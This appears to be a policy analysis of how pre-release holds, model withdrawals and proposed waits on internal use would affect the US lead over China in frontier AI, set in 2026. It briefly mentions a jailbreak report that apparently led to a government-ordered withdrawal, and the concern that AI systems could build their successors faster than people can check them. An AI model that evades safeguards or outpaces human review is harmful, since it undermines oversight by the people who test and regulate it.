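A trigger would save frontier developers little because disclosure already costs them little. Automation also doesn't remove the delay Krishnan describes if it comes from people deciding whether a test result is acceptable. A regulator may hesitate to trust a safety report written by the model under test or a closely related model, so humans would still have to check the most important findings.

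Small firms have more to gain from using AI for compliance work. If AI did 80% of the work on California's two privacy rules, the first-year cost for the business with a $100,000 AI budget would fall from $28,600–39,600 to about $5,700–7,900, plus the price of the AI. So a trigger would suit a law like Colorado's better than it would suit SB 53.

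## Rules that delay or withdraw models in both countries

Disclosure laws require frontier developers to spend money and staff time, which the richest of them can easily spare. But a rule that imposes a 30-day hold delays a company that spends $19 billion a year on compute by as long as it delays a start-up. How much such a hold shortens the American lead depends on what has to wait.

### Holds on release, internal use and training

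A government can delay a model's training, its use by the developer's own researchers, or its public release. Each day of delay to the release shortens the public lead by up to a day, but the true lead may stay the same because the developer's researchers can still use the new model. Delaying internal use slows the developer's research.

A hypothetical developer finishes a new model every four months and uses each one to build the next. The table shows the month in which each model reaches the public.

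| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Two-month hold on release | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Two-month hold on internal use | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The hold on release makes every model two months late. The hold on internal use delays each model by two months more than the last, so the fourth is six months late. The row for internal use assumes that research stops completely during each wait, but researchers would carry on with the previous model, so the real loss would be smaller.

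Delaying an American release can also slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models once they can use them. The newsletter post *America First* argues that pacing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too, and that slower releases need not mean much slower progress inside the companies, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. Suppose a 30-day hold in the United States delays the next Chinese model by ten days and doesn't slow American research. The American lead in released models would shrink by 20 days, but the lead in models still under development would grow by ten.

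### What the US government did in 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up the voluntary review that Sacks praised for its 30-day limit. According to the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

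The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves, so the public could wait more than 30 days. The review can also cost less than 30 days, because it can overlap with the developer's own testing:

added delay = length of review − time the developer would have spent on testing anyway

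A 30-day review that runs alongside a developer's own tests would delay release by ten days if those tests take 20 days, and not at all if they take 40. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024. It prefers that voluntary arrangement, with access a few weeks before release, to a formal approval power that later administrations could use for political ends.

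The order says it authorizes no mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration couldn't have created a licensing system without a statute. Critics still saw the order as a step toward such a system, and a critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called the cut from 90 days to 30 a very small concession.

#### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

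On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The department did not rely on Trump's order. The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality, and restored them on July 1.

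Amodei had asked for a power of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published that week. He wrote that models should go through rigorous testing, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fell short, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But the government applied no formal tests and no agreed threshold. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, its decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer calls this "the worst version" of a licensing system because it applies after release and is unpredictable.

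The 19-day withdrawal probably shortened the American lead by less than 19 days, because the best models from other American developers stayed available. Its effect on research is harder to judge. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. If the department's order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, it slowed the company's research as well as its sales.

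#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small number of organizations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, and warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. The restricted stage seems to have been short, since people were voting on comparisons between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 within weeks of Kimi K3's release on July 16.

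Stratfor's point about foreign sales is stronger than its point about innovation. A bank in Frankfurt that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to prefer an open-weight model it can run on its own computers, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The lost sales could continue after the 19 days, though they would reduce revenue and market share before they affected the lead in models.

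#### A framework that the public can't read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That is a reasonable reading after June, because a developer that knows the Commerce Department can shut off a finished product is unlikely to refuse a review beforehand.

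Secrecy can add to the delay, because developers who don't know the threshold can't tell early in training whether their models will need a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also warns against defining the threshold by training compute alone. Fine-tuning and other changes after pretraining can make a model much more capable with little additional compute. A better trigger would account for these changes, but it could send more updates to review.

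The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It relies on developers cooperating, and Chinese companies have little reason to do so. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online on July 27, 11 days after the model came out, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. American officials could test the model but had no power to delay it. Any delay under the framework therefore affects only the American side.

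### Proposals for longer waits

Amodei's November essay goes well beyond the June order. He wants developers to assess a model's risks whenever they begin to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed companies would test the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the developer with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's public release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

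His most specific proposal is that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can check them. The wait applies to internal use, so a developer could in principle sell the model on the first day.

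Anthropic has begun to slow itself down, and it announced several measures that are easy to confuse:

- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.
- It has put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
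- It has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The pause on release will make Anthropic look further behind in public comparisons than it is. None of the three measures applies to OpenAI or Google, so the measures should have little effect on the overall American lead as long as those companies keep up their pace.

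#### How much a wait slows research

Two groups have tested the waiting period with the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. The project's own results are in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

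| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can fully automate AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays grow from one milestone to the next because each generation of models has to wait, but they grow slowly because researchers keep working during each wait with a model that is only slightly worse. If research stopped during every 60-day wait, six generations would take 360 days longer. The modelled delay is 126 days, about a third of that.

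Delaying one pretraining run matters much less. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. Research and post-training continue while the large run is on hold.

All these figures are medians from one simulation with very wide uncertainty. Lifland also assumes that, from January 2027, every incremental improvement would have to wait. That is stricter than delaying only significantly stronger models, so a real rule would probably have a smaller effect.

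#### Critics of the plan

Many critics think the plan is too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his plan would not provide that much time, and their figure of 126 days supports that conclusion.

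Others object because the proposal comes from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition pushes companies to take risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could benefit from rules that slow everyone down, which is a reason to let a public agency set the length of the wait, as Amodei also proposes for the legal version.

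Lifland supports the power to block a model but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. The June withdrawal illustrates this difficulty.

#### Congress

Congress had not turned any of this into law by early December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to write the main state laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own. OpenAI also wants CAISI, which already tests models for the Commerce Department, to be the main institution for evaluating models and measuring how far AI is improving itself.

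Amodei disagrees about the states, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. A single federal review would make a developer wait once. If several states each required approval, simultaneous reviews would delay the developer for as long as the slowest one took, and the delays from consecutive reviews would add up.

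### How the waits compare with the lead

Chinese models were roughly three to nine months behind American ones at the end of 2026. The table compares each wait with both ends of that range. It shows the most the public lead could shrink if every leading American developer had to wait, no part of the wait overlapped with other work, and Chinese developers didn't slow down.

| Wait | Days | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
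|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial wait before research use | 14 | 15% | 5% |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 | 21% | 7% |
| Longest government access under the June order | 30 | 33% | 11% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 42 | 46% | 15% |
| Amodei's proposed wait, lower end | 60 | 66% | 22% |
| Amodei's proposed wait, upper end | 90 | 99% | 33% |

A full 30-day hold would use up about 15 times as much of the lead as disclosure and auditing, which would take two days by Alexander's 2% estimate. Sacks' objection to waiting is therefore sound, even if his broader objection to safety rules isn't. His relief at the cut from 90 days to 30 also makes sense, because 90 days could use up the whole lead if the shortest estimate of it is right.

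The middle of the range is the most plausible basis for the comparison. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) reached the same figure from Epoch's index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, got a score that an American model had first passed in April. A 30-day hold uses up a sixth of a six-month lead, and a 90-day hold uses up half.

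The 60-to-90-day wait in the table also needs a qualification. Because it applies to research, it would have almost no effect on the public lead at first, but the effect would grow. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days. If Chinese progress didn't slow as well, that delay would more than erase a three-month lead and would take up just under half of a nine-month one.

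### China's approval system

China's formal approval system is older than the voluntary one in the United States. The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Before a company can offer the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures exempt research and internal use. Like the June order, they can hold back a release without stopping development.

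The security assessment deals largely with what a model will say. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce, for example, calls to overthrow the state. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out tests for this. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops developers from passing by making a model refuse everything.

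Since September 2025, services must also label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a hidden mark in the file's data and, in many cases, a visible notice. Labeling takes engineering work but doesn't delay a model for long. Lawmakers then added an AI provision to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, promising support for research along with stronger risk monitoring and ethical rules. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but China has so far kept to narrower rules that it can change quickly.

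#### How long approval takes

China's regulator publishes lists of registered services but not how long each company waited. The clearest early case is Baidu's Ernie Bot, which Baidu presented on March 16, 2023 and opened to the general public five and a half months later, on August 31, after receiving one of the first approvals. Regulators were still writing the rules for most of that time, so a normal review should be shorter.

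By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. Registration therefore didn't keep many companies out of the market, though the total doesn't measure how long it delayed each one.

#### Whether it slowed Chinese developers

China's rules requiring approval before release were in force throughout the period when Chinese models caught up fastest. Their lag behind American models fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about four in January 2025. Approval before release is therefore compatible with rapid progress, which counts against the claim that any country adopting such a system would lose the AI race.

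The review system may still have delayed Chinese models. If reviews held them back by a month, the four-month lag would have been three months without them. Chinese developers were also improving for other reasons, including published methods and distillation, and these gains could have outweighed a delay. Testing this would require comparing the time between training and release in both countries, but neither developers nor regulators publish those dates.

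The delay may also be small for the leading developers. Registration applies to a public service, so a company may be able to improve the model behind a registered service without registering again, and it can prepare for the tests during training. Rehearsing answers would help less in an American review of whether a model can help build a weapon. China's experience is better evidence about the effects of a routine hold on release than about those of a 60-day stop on internal use, which China doesn't impose.

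### Can a lead pay for caution?

Supporters of a slowdown argue that a country with a lead can give up some of it for safety. Abu Baker argues that a one-month slowdown would not let China catch up, so the American companies could begin without an international agreement. Every estimate of China's lag supports this claim for a single month, but that doesn't settle what happens afterward, when the next model raises the same concerns.

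Parrack offers a stronger version, in which the United States gives up compute rather than months of time. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The developer could give up part of that speed, use the freed chips for safety and security, and still keep pace. He adds that accidents, including failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, so a steadier pace might lose little or no time overall.

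Parrack's estimate of research speed doesn't fit the past very well. A developer that worked 1.9 times as fast as its competitor would do almost 23 months of the competitor's research in a year, so its lead would grow by about 11 months a year. But the American lead shrank after 2024, probably because methods spread. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. He may well be right, but an American government that slowed its developers now would be relying on that forecast.

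#### Why pacing depends on chips

Amodei pairs his slowdown with tighter limits on chips, and Mowshowitz supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act for this purpose. Under the lag formula, tighter chip limits can offset the lead lost to a slowdown. On Rhodium's projection for 2027, strict enforcement of the existing controls would add about 2.3 months, or 70 days, to the American lead. That would more than offset a 60-day hold on release and would offset most of a 90-day one. If Chinese companies instead bought 890,000 H200s, they would gain about 46 days. Combined with a 60-day hold, the sale would reduce the American lead by about 106 days.

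The timing is less favorable than the totals because delaying a model's release shortens the public lead immediately, while a loss of chips affects Chinese models only as developers finish new ones. To keep the lead steady, a government would have to tighten chip controls first and slow its own developers later.

CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips for one laboratory, which is a reason to doubt the whole exchange. It believes China already has enough to match training runs on roughly 100,000 chips, though it expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. A slowdown that kept the largest American runs small would let China match them for longer. Limits on research use would avoid this problem better than limits on the size of training runs, because the number of chips needed for a frontier model could keep rising.

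Anthropic argues that a well-defended lead in compute would make China more willing to discuss safety. It could instead make China less willing, since Chinese officials may see a proposal for both countries to slow down as a way to preserve an American advantage that export controls created. There is little evidence on which reaction is more likely.

#### Pauses longer than the lead

The United States cannot delay its models by more than its lead over China without falling behind, and the largest estimate of that lead is nine months. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would exceed the lead unless Chinese progress also slowed, either by agreement or because China lacked chips and American models to learn from. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He would therefore pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks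 failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar idea for a single company. The company would stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody else followed. Irving was answering Scott Alexander, who had argued against pauses by one company alone.

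Setting a condition for resuming limits the time lost to a pause. If one American company paused for 60 days and nobody joined, it would fall up to 60 days behind its domestic competitors, but the national lead would hardly change. If all American developers paused for 60 days while waiting for an answer from Beijing, the country could lose up to two months. Irving concedes that it would be hard to decide whether others had responded, because the evidence would be ambiguous and companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence.
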